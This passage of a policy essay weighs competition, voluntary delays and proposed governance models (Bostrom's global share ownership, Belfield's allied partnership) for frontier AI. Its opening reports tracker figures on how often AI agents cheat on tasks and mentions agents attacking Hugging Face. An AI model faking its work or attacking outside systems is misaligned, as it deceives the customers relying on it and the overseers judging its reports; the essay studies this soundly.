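In early December the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes tests of how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 percent, so rates can differ almost as much within one company as between companies.

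These companies all face the same competition, so competition doesn't make every lab careless or every lab careful. Customers have a reason to avoid an agent that fakes its work, and a public ranking helps them do it without any new law. The tracker is too new to show whether they will. Cheating also harms the customers themselves, whereas they have much less reason to care whether a model would help somebody else attack a hospital.

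OpenAI's behavior gives some support to the optimists. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest rate of cheating. Caution seems to have delayed the company by a month or two and may have given it a better product. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face a few months earlier, and nobody outside the company could have forced it to delay the release.

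Anthropic's delay shows the limit of what one careful company can achieve. On November 30 Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though smaller experiments would continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. At that rate, a company has to delay its own training by two or three weeks to postpone those capabilities by one day. Such a small effect isn't surprising if rivals keep working, and it gives a company little reason to wait unless the time also improves its own model.

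Competition can reward safety that makes a product better, but it is bad at producing a general slowdown. The companies could agree to slow down together, but an agreement among competitors to produce less raises antitrust concerns, usually for good reason. Congress could allow agreements that cover only safety and require the companies to publish them, or it could impose the same pause on everyone. Both options would go beyond light rules, but neither would require the government to own a lab. Neither would bind China, but a pause inside a government project wouldn't either.

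### Two middle courses

Some writers want more structure than light rules provide without handing AI to one government. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people all over the world own shares in them. Foreign governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The US government would keep its power to regulate the companies, vet their staff and stop a dangerous model, but it would give up its power to nationalize them, as far as laws and treaties can bind it.

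Bostrom aims to give powerful people everywhere, including in China, a reason to protect the companies instead of seizing them or racing against them. He also argues that the result would be fairer than a US government project, which would leave out the 95.8 percent of people who aren't American. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. World stock ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else would score 0.96. But the comparison equates a share in a company with a vote, and most people in the world own no shares and lack the money to buy them.

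Bostrom's model avoids the objection to state ownership, and it keeps officials away from research better than a government lab would. Whether it also avoids the objection about capture depends on the number of companies. The version with several companies looks much like the present. In the version with only one, Bostrom suggests that governments might subsidize the company, waive antitrust law and restrict its competitors' access to chips, which are very nearly the favors that Stigler thought every industry wants from the state.

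It also does little about theft, and may make it worse, because he would spread data centers across several countries so that no single government could seize them all. He also admits that very fast progress might require officials to work inside the company, and by then a promise not to nationalize might not mean much.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most advanced models together. It would start with a pilot project, grow if that worked, and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Training would happen at a few heavily guarded sites. Countries would have a reason to join because members would get the scarce chips that frontier models need. Belfield thinks this would be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than a project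 run by one country or by large technology companies.

The partnership addresses more of the security premise than Bostrom's model does. It pools computing power, ends the race among the companies that join and allows much better protection against theft. The objection about unchecked power also applies less to it, because a president who wanted to misuse the models would have to get past the allies, or at least their staff.

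The other objections still apply. One partnership would try fewer methods than competing labs, and several governments would argue over who ran it and what it studied. The companies inside it would have a strong interest in keeping others out. Belfield also assumes that progress will continue to depend mainly on computing power, and says the case would be much weaker if it didn't.

The Manhattan Project was partly an allied effort, and its history is discouraging on both security and trust. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, joined it with the British team, and Congress cut Britain off from nuclear secrets soon after the war. Allies in an AI partnership would want to run the model weights on their own soil, and each extra copy would give spies another opportunity to steal them.
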